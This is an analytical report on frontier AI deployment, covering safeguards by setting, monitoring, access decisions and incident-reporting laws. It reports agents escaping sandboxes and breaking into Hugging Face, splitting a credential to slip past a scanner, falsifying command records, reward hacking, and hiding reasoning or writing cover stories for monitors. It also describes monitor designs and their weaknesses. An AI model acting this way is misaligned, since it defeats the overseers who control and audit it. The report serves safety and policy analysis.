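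Nobody can tell from transcripts alone whether the agents in the Hugging Face incident had drifted from their default character, so the incident does not yet help settle this dispute. An agent might break rules after drifting, or it might do so in its usual character because training had rewarded persistence. Telling these apart would require measuring the models' internal activity, as Lu and colleagues did with open models.

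### Harms by setting

In this table, "addressed" means a persona control acts on the cause of the harm and has worked in tests, though some of the harm may remain.

| Setting | Harm | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Drift into supporting delusions or isolation | Addressed | Capping made replies more cautious in replayed conversations |
| Public chat | Role-play jailbreaks | Partly addressed | Capping stops many but not all |
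| Public chat | Dangerous help for a user with a false story | Partly addressed | Training can teach refusals, but the model cannot verify the story |
| Public chat | Persuasion ordered by whoever writes the system prompt | Not addressed | That person can also set the character |
| Business use | Blackmail or sabotage by an agent | Addressed | Newer training cut it sharply in simulations |
| Business use | Cheating and false reports of success | Partly addressed | Good character helps less where training rewarded cheating |
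| Business use | Damage from a mistaken belief or excess permissions | Not addressed | Character supplies no missing facts and removes no access |
| Business use | Prompt injection | Not addressed | A helpful agent can follow the wrong person's instructions |
| Internal deployment | Cheating that spreads into wider misalignment | Partly addressed | Inoculation can limit the spread but leaves the cheating |
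| Internal deployment | Misuse of helpful-only models or editable prompts | Not addressed | Staff can remove or replace the character |
| Internal deployment | Theft of the weights | Not addressed | A thief can retrain the model and switch off capping |

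## Choosing safeguards and access for each setting

Many harms require safeguards other than persona controls, and the most important safeguards differ between settings. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided safeguards for the company's own models in a similar way: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access.

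| Setting | Main safeguards | Why these | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Classifiers and account rules | The developer cannot check who is asking, but it can check what they ask for | Wrongly refused questions, computing power, stored conversations |
| Business use | Narrow permissions, human approval, reversible actions | The damage depends on what the agent can change, and the business knows what it should change | Slower work and less useful agents |
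| Internal deployment | Isolation, tests before first use, monitoring of training runs, protected weights, the power to stop a run | The model is new and may reach the systems that make its successor | Research time, computing power, delayed releases |

### Safeguards for customers

Classifiers use computing power on every exchange, including harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage screening cut this overhead by a factor of 5.4, with similar robustness. For example, classifiers that added 27% to the cost of running a chatbot would add only 5% with this method. The first-stage classifier uses little computing power and can be oversensitive, because a user it wrongly flags gets a second check instead of a refusal.

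Account rules help against people who spread an attack over many harmless-looking requests. To find such a pattern, the developer has to store and search conversations, so every user loses some privacy. Anthropic's updates to Fable and Mythos at the start of September 2026 addressed customer complaints about data sharing, price and excessive refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

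A business can set limits that the developer cannot, because it knows what its agent is for. An agent that answers questions about employee leave does not need to read payroll records. Such limits make the agent less useful, since it will sometimes need a file it cannot open and have to wait for someone to provide it.

The time spent on approvals depends on which actions need them. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, of which 280 only read files or write drafts and 20 change something. If each approval takes a minute, approving everything takes five hours a day, while approving only the changes takes 20 minutes. If the business can undo 15 of the changes, it can check those afterwards instead of approving them first, which leaves five minutes of approvals a day.

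To undo an action, the business has to keep the old version, for example by holding deleted files for a week. This means it also keeps personal data for a week after a customer asks it to delete the data. Nobody can take back an e-mail that has reached a stranger, so an approver's time is better spent reviewing outgoing e-mails than edits to a document.

Approving actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, split a credential in two to get it past a scanner. After that incident, OpenAI built a monitor for its own staff that reads the whole session. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Any business whose agents run for hours also needs to catch harmful sequences that single approvals can miss. The monitor also interrupts harmless work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been tuning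 it to interrupt less.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed command would have shut down every process the model could stop on the machine, but it timed out before it ran. The low rating seems to reflect that lucky outcome more than the action, and a business running a live service on that machine would probably have rated the command as more severe.

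### Safeguards before and during internal use

Isolation matters most while a model is still in training, because it may not yet have finished its safety training. OpenAI's plan of action after the Hugging Face break-in says that the company now blocks both direct and indirect routes to the internet for high-risk work, including the package service the agents exploited. It also requires untrusted code written by models to run in virtual machines, which imitate separate computers. One set of network controls surrounds the sandbox and an independent set surrounds the wider cluster, so a single failure should not open a way out.

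Stricter isolation can also give agents more reason to break out. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its sandbox blocked access to Google Drive, so the agent attacked the package service to try to reach the files. Blocking more of the internet will produce more tasks like this unless someone checks that agents can get everything they need for their work. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes offline environments for training and testing, which should help if they contain the material the tasks require.

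The company then had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. It reports that they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These results suggest that isolation delays a persistent model but cannot be the only safeguard.

Testing a model before its first internal use can catch problems before it works on the company's code. Anthropic, for example, ran a 24-hour alignment test of Mythos Preview before using it internally. A one-day test is a small delay for a model that staff will use for months, but it is too short to reveal behaviour that appears only in runs lasting several days.

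Anthropic does not appear to test every internal model as thoroughly as the ones it sells. It had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2. Yet staff used the model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. METR's assessment in early 2026 covered Google but did not compare companies, so it can't be used to compare Google DeepMind's checks with Anthropic's.

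Under its plan, OpenAI also runs alignment tests on models it never releases, including checkpoints and the "teacher" models used for distillation. Distillation trains another model on the teacher's outputs, so a fault in the teacher can pass to a model that customers use.

Passing a fixed set of tests is weak evidence on its own that a model is safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses two reasons: a model may recognise that it is being tested, and results may not carry over to real use. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. Tests built from real failures seem more informative. OpenAI found that when its long-running model improved on such tests, it also behaved more safely in use.

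Protecting the weights depends partly on how much data can leave the network. OpenAI's plan includes alerts for unusual volumes of outgoing data. If a model's weights took up one terabyte, a thief copying them at 100 megabytes per second would need less than three hours. A limit of one gigabyte a day without approval would extend the theft to 1,000 days. The limit would also make researchers wait for approval to move large files out of the network, and it would not stop an employee who can approve transfers.

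### How OpenAI's monitoring changed after July 2026

Before the break-in, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring focused on internal coding. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

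OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The next three are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. SecurityWeek reports that the probes check every word or part of a word the model writes, and that the system passes anomalies to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use.

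This order saves computing power, but missed problems add up if each layer checks only what the previous one passed on. If each of the four automated layers passes on 95% of the real problems it receives, only about 81% (0.95⁴) would reach a person. Making the early layers more sensitive would raise that share but give the later ones more false alarms to sort through.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* cites a company spokesperson who said customers would not pay for this directly, but the chips used for monitoring are still unavailable for research.

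The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents stole keys, read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a server and created an administrator account. A pause after 30 minutes, at 12:33, would have come two hours before the agents stole the keys.

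Half an hour is still too long for some attacks. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first getting one of the company's servers to reveal its internal settings. OpenAI is working on tools that would automatically end a test if nobody responded to the alert.

Under the new rule, the staff who let the run continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false, but it was real. OpenAI is also deciding in advance who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. In November OpenAI announced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", on its *Safety* news page.

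In August, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. By late October, OpenAI was describing how it would resume frontier training with stronger defences. eWeek expects such pauses to delay new agents.

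In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally each document would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aim for now, because new abilities can appear in ways that are hard to predict. Writing the case before a run would force the developer to state what would make it stop, while a monitor can react only after something has happened. But a developer that approves its own case has an incentive to find it convincing.

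Developers have good reasons not to rely too heavily on monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, METR, 2026) reports several previously unknown weaknesses in the system OpenAI was using up to 21 July. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. If monitors catch a smaller share of what stronger models do, developers will have to compensate by giving those models less authority.

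### Who gets access to a new model

A developer can keep a new model inside the company, give it to selected partners or release it generally with restrictions. It can also decide not to train anything stronger, whatever access it gives to the models it already has.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows how a developer can widen access in stages. In April 2026, after at least six weeks of internal use, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software before models with similar hacking abilities became common. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, which offered the same class of ability to everyone, with classifiers covering hacking and biology.

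The partner stage gives defenders a head start, but they need time to repair the flaws they find. Suppose the partners find 1,000 serious flaws and can repair 50 a week. If the public gets a similar model after eight weeks, 400 flaws will have been repaired and 600 will still be open. The public model's classifiers then have to keep attackers from using it to find those 600. A longer partner stage would leave fewer flaws for the classifiers to cover, but organisations outside the programme would have to wait longer for the same help.

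Partner access also cannot test safeguards that exist only in the public version. Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and Willison criticised a hidden restriction in them, so a longer trial of Mythos Preview with partners might have revealed neither.

OpenAI divided access by ability when it prepared Astra for release. In early September it said that the model would soon be broadly available, but that only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking abilities at first, according to Axios. With this approach, ordinary customers don't have to wait long for the model's other abilities. But the restrictions have to separate hacking from ordinary programming, which is often difficult for classifiers.

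OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed that summer about whether to pause. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The decision therefore depends on whether Anthropic follows them. Outsiders have reason to want that checked, because the company failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months.

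### The debate over keeping models inside

Mills reported that by November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Her sources said the newest internal models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

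Her sources worried that more capable models get better at reward hacking and that the most advanced ones show less of their reasoning. Some models have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. The sources were anonymous and disagreed about the remedy, so her report does not show how common each view is. Worried employees may also be more likely than others to speak to a journalist. Still, the concern about reward hacking matches what investigators found after the Hugging Face incident, and the concern about hidden reasoning fits the AI Security Institute's warning.

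Keeping a model internal helps prevent misuse, because criminals cannot send it requests and outsiders cannot spend months looking for a jailbreak. The public can still benefit from what the model produces. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Some people Mills spoke to suggested that companies could keep their strongest models internal and offer outsiders the models' help through products for business, science and mathematics. A narrow product would give attackers fewer ways to use the model. But if customers can send it their own text and files, some of the risks of business use return, including prompt injection.

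The case for internal-only use is much weaker if the main fear is that people will lose control of the model, because the model can have the most authority inside the company, where outsiders see the least. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. Internal-only use also leaves the risks from staff, thieves and concentrated power in place.

Withholding a model from the public may mean it gets less testing. A planned release gives the company a deadline for safety tests and a reason to publish the results. After the release, customers and researchers find faults the company missed. Without a release, the company has to hold itself to testing and publishing, or invite outsiders to test the model. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September 2026 with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the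 previous six months, partly substitutes for public scrutiny. Such reports cover only problems that OpenAI has noticed and chosen to publish, so they leave out any it has overlooked that public users could find.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic also said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. In these replies, neither company committed to stopping if it found a particular result. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

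Ending further training would prevent the risks that come from stronger models, but existing models would still need safeguards. A company that stopped alone might also lose its lead to a less careful rival, along with some influence over how others behave. This is one argument for industry-wide limits. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed such limits, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. A temporary pause is easier for one company to accept, and it can be enough if the problem is specific, such as a flaw in a sandbox. A pause of a few weeks is unlikely to be enough if nobody knows how to control a model that can deceive its monitors.

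### One hypothetical model in all three settings

Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds serious software flaws better than any released model but offers little new help with biology. The model tries to leave its sandbox in one of every 200 runs where the task is impossible. It resists prompt injection about as well as the best current models.

The decision about internal use comes first, because the model can do harm inside the company before any customer has it. A reasonable start would be to train the model further against escapes and then let 50 engineers use it on isolated copies of the code. The engineers would approve every change, and the model would have no access to training runs or weights.

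During the trial, the developer gives the model another 3,000 impossible tasks, and the monitor reports no escape attempts. If the model still tried to escape in one run in 1,000, the chance of seeing no attempts would be about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. But this assumes that the monitor catches every attempt. If it catches only half, a rate of one in 500 would give the same 5% chance, and would mean 200 attempts over 100,000 such runs. The developer therefore also has to measure what share of attempts the monitor catches, for example by planting known bad runs among the real ones and counting how many it flags.

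| Setting | First decision | Evidence for wider access | Evidence for narrower access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | 50 engineers, isolated code, every change approved | Few or no escape attempts, and a monitor that catches nearly all planted ones | A real escape, or signs that the model hides its reasoning |
| Business use | Selected makers of widely used software | Partners have repaired most of the serious flaws they found | Misuse by a partner's staff, or a successful hijacking of its agent |
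| Public chat | No access until hacking classifiers pass outside tests | Long outside tests find no cheap way around the classifiers | A jailbreak that works on many kinds of hacking request |

For business use, the developer starts with companies that maintain widely used software, since each flaw they repair protects many people. Other businesses wait for a version with classifiers that detect hacking. That version will still need limited permissions, and each business should first try the agent on a copy of its data. If the agent deletes the wrong records in the copy, it is not ready for the live database, even if it did well on the developer's tests.

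Decisions about public use depend partly on what other companies do. If a rival publishes an open-weight model with the same hacking ability, attackers can use that instead, and strict classifiers on the developer's model will mostly inconvenience defenders. The developer could then relax those classifiers. The rival's release would not justify relaxing the limits on internal use, because it does not make the developer's model safer around the developer's own training systems.

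The developer also has to decide whether to train a stronger successor. If the monitor catches almost all the planted runs and the model stays within its limits, training can go ahead under the same checks. If the model has learned to get past the monitor, the developer should stop using it for any research that contributes to the successor and delay training until outside testers confirm that a new monitor works.

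## What laws and disclosure rules require in each setting

Developers still make most decisions about access themselves. The law mainly governs what they must write down, publish and report to a regulator, and many of those duties begin only when they make a model available outside the company. California and New York have added duties for internal use, and the EU's rules probably cover some internal use too.

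### The three main regimes

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it makes the model available to a third party, including selected business partners but not outside evaluators.

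Large developers have separate duties for internal use. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that an internal model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident, so an agent that wipes one company's database falls far below the threshold.

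The public never sees the summaries. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. This looks like a mistake, because the contractors who used Anthropic's models without bioweapon filters might have been the first to notice misuse.

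New York's RAISE Act covers the same models. Lawmakers replaced much of its original text with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's law is stricter in a few ways. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, reports are due quarterly unless the regulator agrees to another schedule. Before large developers develop or run a frontier model in the state, they must also file a statement identifying themselves, their main owners and their contacts. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a frontier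 AI law too.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They apply to developers that place a model on the EU market. Kwon and Casper explain how the rules may also apply to a model that is only used internally. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) adds that a model built into such a system should count as placed on the market. The rules could therefore apply to the model behind an internal coding agent.

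The same recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that research on a future model fits this exception. That argument seems weak when an agent writes training code for the next commercial release, but Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries of the Act as untested.

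Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But this information goes in a detailed report due when the model goes on the market. For a model used only inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly the company's general safety framework.

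| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Event that triggers a report on a model | Making it available to a third party | Making it available to a third party | Placing it on the market |
| Does internal use count? | Yes, under separate duties | Yes, under separate duties | Probably, with exceptions |
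| What the regulator learns about internal use | A risk summary every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | A risk summary every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | A general framework, with details once the model is on the market |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
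| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | Within the same range |

### Whether the July 2026 attack was reportable

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to bring it out. New York uses the same definitions.

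After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack did not fit the categories of reportable incident that require death, injury or catastrophic harm. It came closer to fitting the category for deception, because some agents falsified the record of commands they had run. That category excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, so the exception arguably did not apply. Someone would still have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law gives no method for judging this.

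OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced its role the next day. Even if the attack had counted as a reportable incident, the state deadlines would not have made OpenAI disclose its role sooner. New York would have given it until 23 July to report, and California until 4 August.

The result would be different if the duty to report had started with the first serious warning, an alert OpenAI received on 27 June that agents had taken control of an internal service. A 72-hour deadline would then have expired on 30 June, eleven days before agents entered Hugging Face's servers. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. Faster reporting would therefore help most if the law also covered near misses, which it now mostly leaves out.

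The EU Code comes closer to covering such an attack. According to Kwon and Casper, its duty to report incidents includes serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life, even if the developer never releases the model.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho's outlet that the governor should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047. The governor had vetoed that bill and later signed the narrower SB 53.

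### Three gaps in the rules

In a January 2026 analysis, Kwon and Casper identify three reasons why internal systems can escape rules meant to cover them. New York has since finalised its law, but all three still apply.

Both state laws expect a developer to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively", so their scope is unclear. Whether the prototype behind most of the July attack was used extensively depends on whether a regulator counts people or agents. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, but more than a thousand copies of the model used the agents' message board.

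Another gap arises because developers assess a model at fixed times while the model keeps changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January and then gets daily training and new tools throughout February. The developer decides which changes are big enough to report, and may judge each one too small. If 40 updates each make a model 1% better at finding software flaws, together they make it about 49% better (1.01⁴⁰ ≈ 1.49). A developer that reassesses only when a single update brings a 5% gain would not reassess after any of them.

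Quarterly summaries should eventually include such changes, but they can arrive late. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for 42 days before announcing it. If a summary is due every 91 days and the start date is unrelated to the reporting schedule, the chance that a due date falls within those 42 days is about 46%. If none does, the regulator might first learn about the model from the news.

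Regulators also lack the information they need to know where to look. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know that a company had a powerful model. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run one internally for years without anybody asking. New York's filing requirement lets the state know which companies to ask, but not what models they are running.

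Regulators cannot easily check the information they do receive. Both state laws call for summaries of risk assessments but not the test results behind them. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend California's approach as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require. Under this approach, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. Kwon and Casper, however, find that the law itself provides no independent means of checking. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents.

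### Rules tied to release, and two alternatives

Several US federal measures are tied to a model's release. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, so the government would have gotten access after about five months of internal use at the earliest. Access to Mythos Preview 30 days before its April announcement would have begun 12 days into internal use. Anthropic did not plan to release its Model 2, so the government would never have gotten access to it under this framework.

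The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials could then block a release, which they cannot do under a voluntary arrangement. But the requirement would not cover models kept for internal use, and it could give developers another reason not to release their strongest models.

The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine internal use as it happens. Kwon and Casper mention a precedent in nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. Evaluators would need the skill to understand what they saw and the right to inspect systems the company would rather not show. METR's 2026 assessment had a weaker basis, since companies could withdraw from it without anyone knowing.

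Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system in an emergency. The developer could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

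The House bill could have helped in July only if it covers models being tested. Tom's Hardware says the shutdown power applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, which would leave out a research prototype running a benchmark. The July attack better fits the broader trigger described in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, which includes loss of control, as well as unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

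The same issue affects any duty to report incidents. If the duty excluded all structured testing, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report, because the agents were taking a test throughout. Ending the exclusion once an agent reached a computer outside the test would have required OpenAI to report the break-in, while still sparing developers from reporting thousands of harmless sandbox experiments.

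Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that kill switch proposals don't make clear who can order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Shutting down a model used by thousands of businesses could do serious damage. But stopping an internal test usually harms nobody outside the company, so lawmakers could reasonably set a much lower threshold for it.

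### Duties on businesses and consumer chatbots

SB 53 and the RAISE Act put no duties on a business that only buys access to a model, but other laws do, whether or not AI caused the problem. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, an organisation must generally tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it. Accidental loss counts as a breach, so an agent could trigger this duty by deleting a European rental firm's bookings as well as by leaking them. A business that keeps no log of what its agent read or changed will struggle to work out what it has to report.

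The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A business using AI this way must assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the supplier's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Because these duties depend on what the business uses the AI for, an agent with dangerously wide permissions could fall outside them if its job is ordinary office work.

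For public chat, the most specific rules concern the conversation itself. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs. If users could reasonably think they are talking to a person, the operator must tell them they are not. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages, including referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the child at least every three hours that it is not human and suggest a break, so a child who has entered a false date of birth may get no reminders.

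SB 243 covers harms that SB 53 does not, because a conversation that contributes to one suicide is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. But little in SB 243 applies to an assistant that gradually encourages a delusion without any mention of suicide.

### What a good report on internal use contains

The laws specify little about what a developer's risk summary should include. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories. The answers in this table are invented examples of the level of detail that would help a regulator.

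| Category | What the developer discloses | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model compares with public ones, and how much computing power it uses | It completes 70% of our engineering test tasks; our best public model completes 45% |
| Usage | The work it does, how long it runs without human steering, and how much of its work experts review | Runs last up to 12 hours, and engineers review 60% of its changes to training code |
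| Safety mitigations | The safeguards, and whether staff have tried to defeat them | The monitor caught 180 of 200 bad runs that we planted |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to bad behaviour | Fifty engineers have access, and any on-call engineer can stop all runs |

Specific answers let a regulator ask better questions than a statement like "We monitor internal use", which could describe almost any system. If a developer reports that its monitor caught 180 of 200 planted runs, the regulator can estimate a detection rate of 90%, give or take about four percentage points, and ask what the 20 missed runs had in common. If the developer's answer on usage shows that nobody reviews 40% of changes to training code, the regulator can ask about those changes too.

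The reporting standard that Delaney and colleagues wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) organises the evidence around two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals it. For each threat, the developer sets out the means, motive and opportunity. For employees, evidence on motive would include how the company vets its staff, and evidence on opportunity would include how many people have each level of access.

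The developer then uses this evidence to argue that the internal model adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. Its report should give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence. If a new model undermines the previous argument, the developer should send an update within 14 days. For Mythos Preview, which entered internal use on 24 February, the update would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement.

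The standard has two weaknesses. It compares a model with public systems, so as public models become more dangerous, a developer could justify more dangerous internal ones. It also leaves out accidents that happen because a task is beyond the model's ability, so a complete report to a regulator could omit a case where an agent accidentally destroyed important data.

Anthropic has published several candid risk reports, which the IAPS standard draws on. In the August 2026 report, for example, it disclosed both Model 2 and the long gap in its classifiers. Delaney and colleagues also cite Anthropic's disclosures that it had accidentally trained some models against their own chains of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic said it was unsure how much this training had affected Mythos Preview.

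Measured against the standard, the reports are weaker on evidence that others can check. Their risk ratings have no numbers, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on AI-run research. Delaney and colleagues say their requests go furthest beyond current practice on insider threats. They want the developer to send information about insider threats to regulators in a separate confidential annex, because publishing how a company vets its staff and limits their access would help a dishonest employee.

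### What companies said about their own practice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, surveyed AI companies in 2025 about how they test models before broad internal use. Its table of answers covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

The answers varied widely. One company said outside evaluators finished their safety tests only after broad internal use began, while another said its evaluators finished before. A third completed outside tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) beforehand. One company had no formal requirements for managing risk in internal deployment, while another said it put the same effort into internal and external deployment.

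OpenAI said it would require extra safeguards during development for any model that had reached, or that it expected to reach, the "Critical" capability level in its safety framework, and that it had no such models. When asked which safeguards it required for broad internal use, such as keeping logs or restricting helpful-only models, it referred to the same answer.

That answer gave the company a lot of discretion below the Critical level, though it has since extended its monitoring. SB 53 now requires large developers to have a formal process for internal risks. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the state laws set no minimum standard for that process. A developer could comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it.

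### Objections to disclosure

Companies have reason to worry that disclosure will help their competitors. Details of how a developer divides its computing power could reveal a training run long before the model is released, and an account of what its agents do could give rivals a new idea. Published data showing a large shift towards AI-run research might also push rivals to speed up their own shift. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only general summaries, sometimes after a delay, and giving the details to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

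This protects trade secrets reasonably well, but it leaves the public depending on the regulator. In California, the public will get only an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027. Readers will not be able to tell whether ten incidents came from one company or from ten. The state could publish more without exposing research plans, for example by listing how many internal models each company had assessed.

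Disclosure can also weaken security. A description of a monitor's blind spots would help a thief or a dishonest employee, and a misaligned model might read it too. Charnock and colleagues reply that giving outsiders private access has made safeguards stronger. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Government testers in the UK and US found universal jailbreaks and other flaws in unreleased classifiers, and the developers used these findings to strengthen the classifiers.

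The regulator's own files are harder to protect. An office that holds detailed accounts of several companies' weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies. California's law limits access to staff who need the information, but that does not stop hackers. Regulators could reduce the danger by examining the most sensitive evidence at the company's premises and keeping only their conclusions.

The remaining complaint is that reporting takes researchers' time and slows their work. Difficult agent benchmarks are expensive to run, and internal models change often. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting results after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and note that developers already run such tests for public releases. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer reuse recent results and send a short update when little has changed.

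Their standard also lets the developer start using a model before reporting on it, so writing the report need not delay research. But the model may then have spent two weeks working on the company's code before a regulator reads why the company thinks it is safe. Requiring the report first would delay each new model by the time it takes to write the report, which may be justified for the most capable models.
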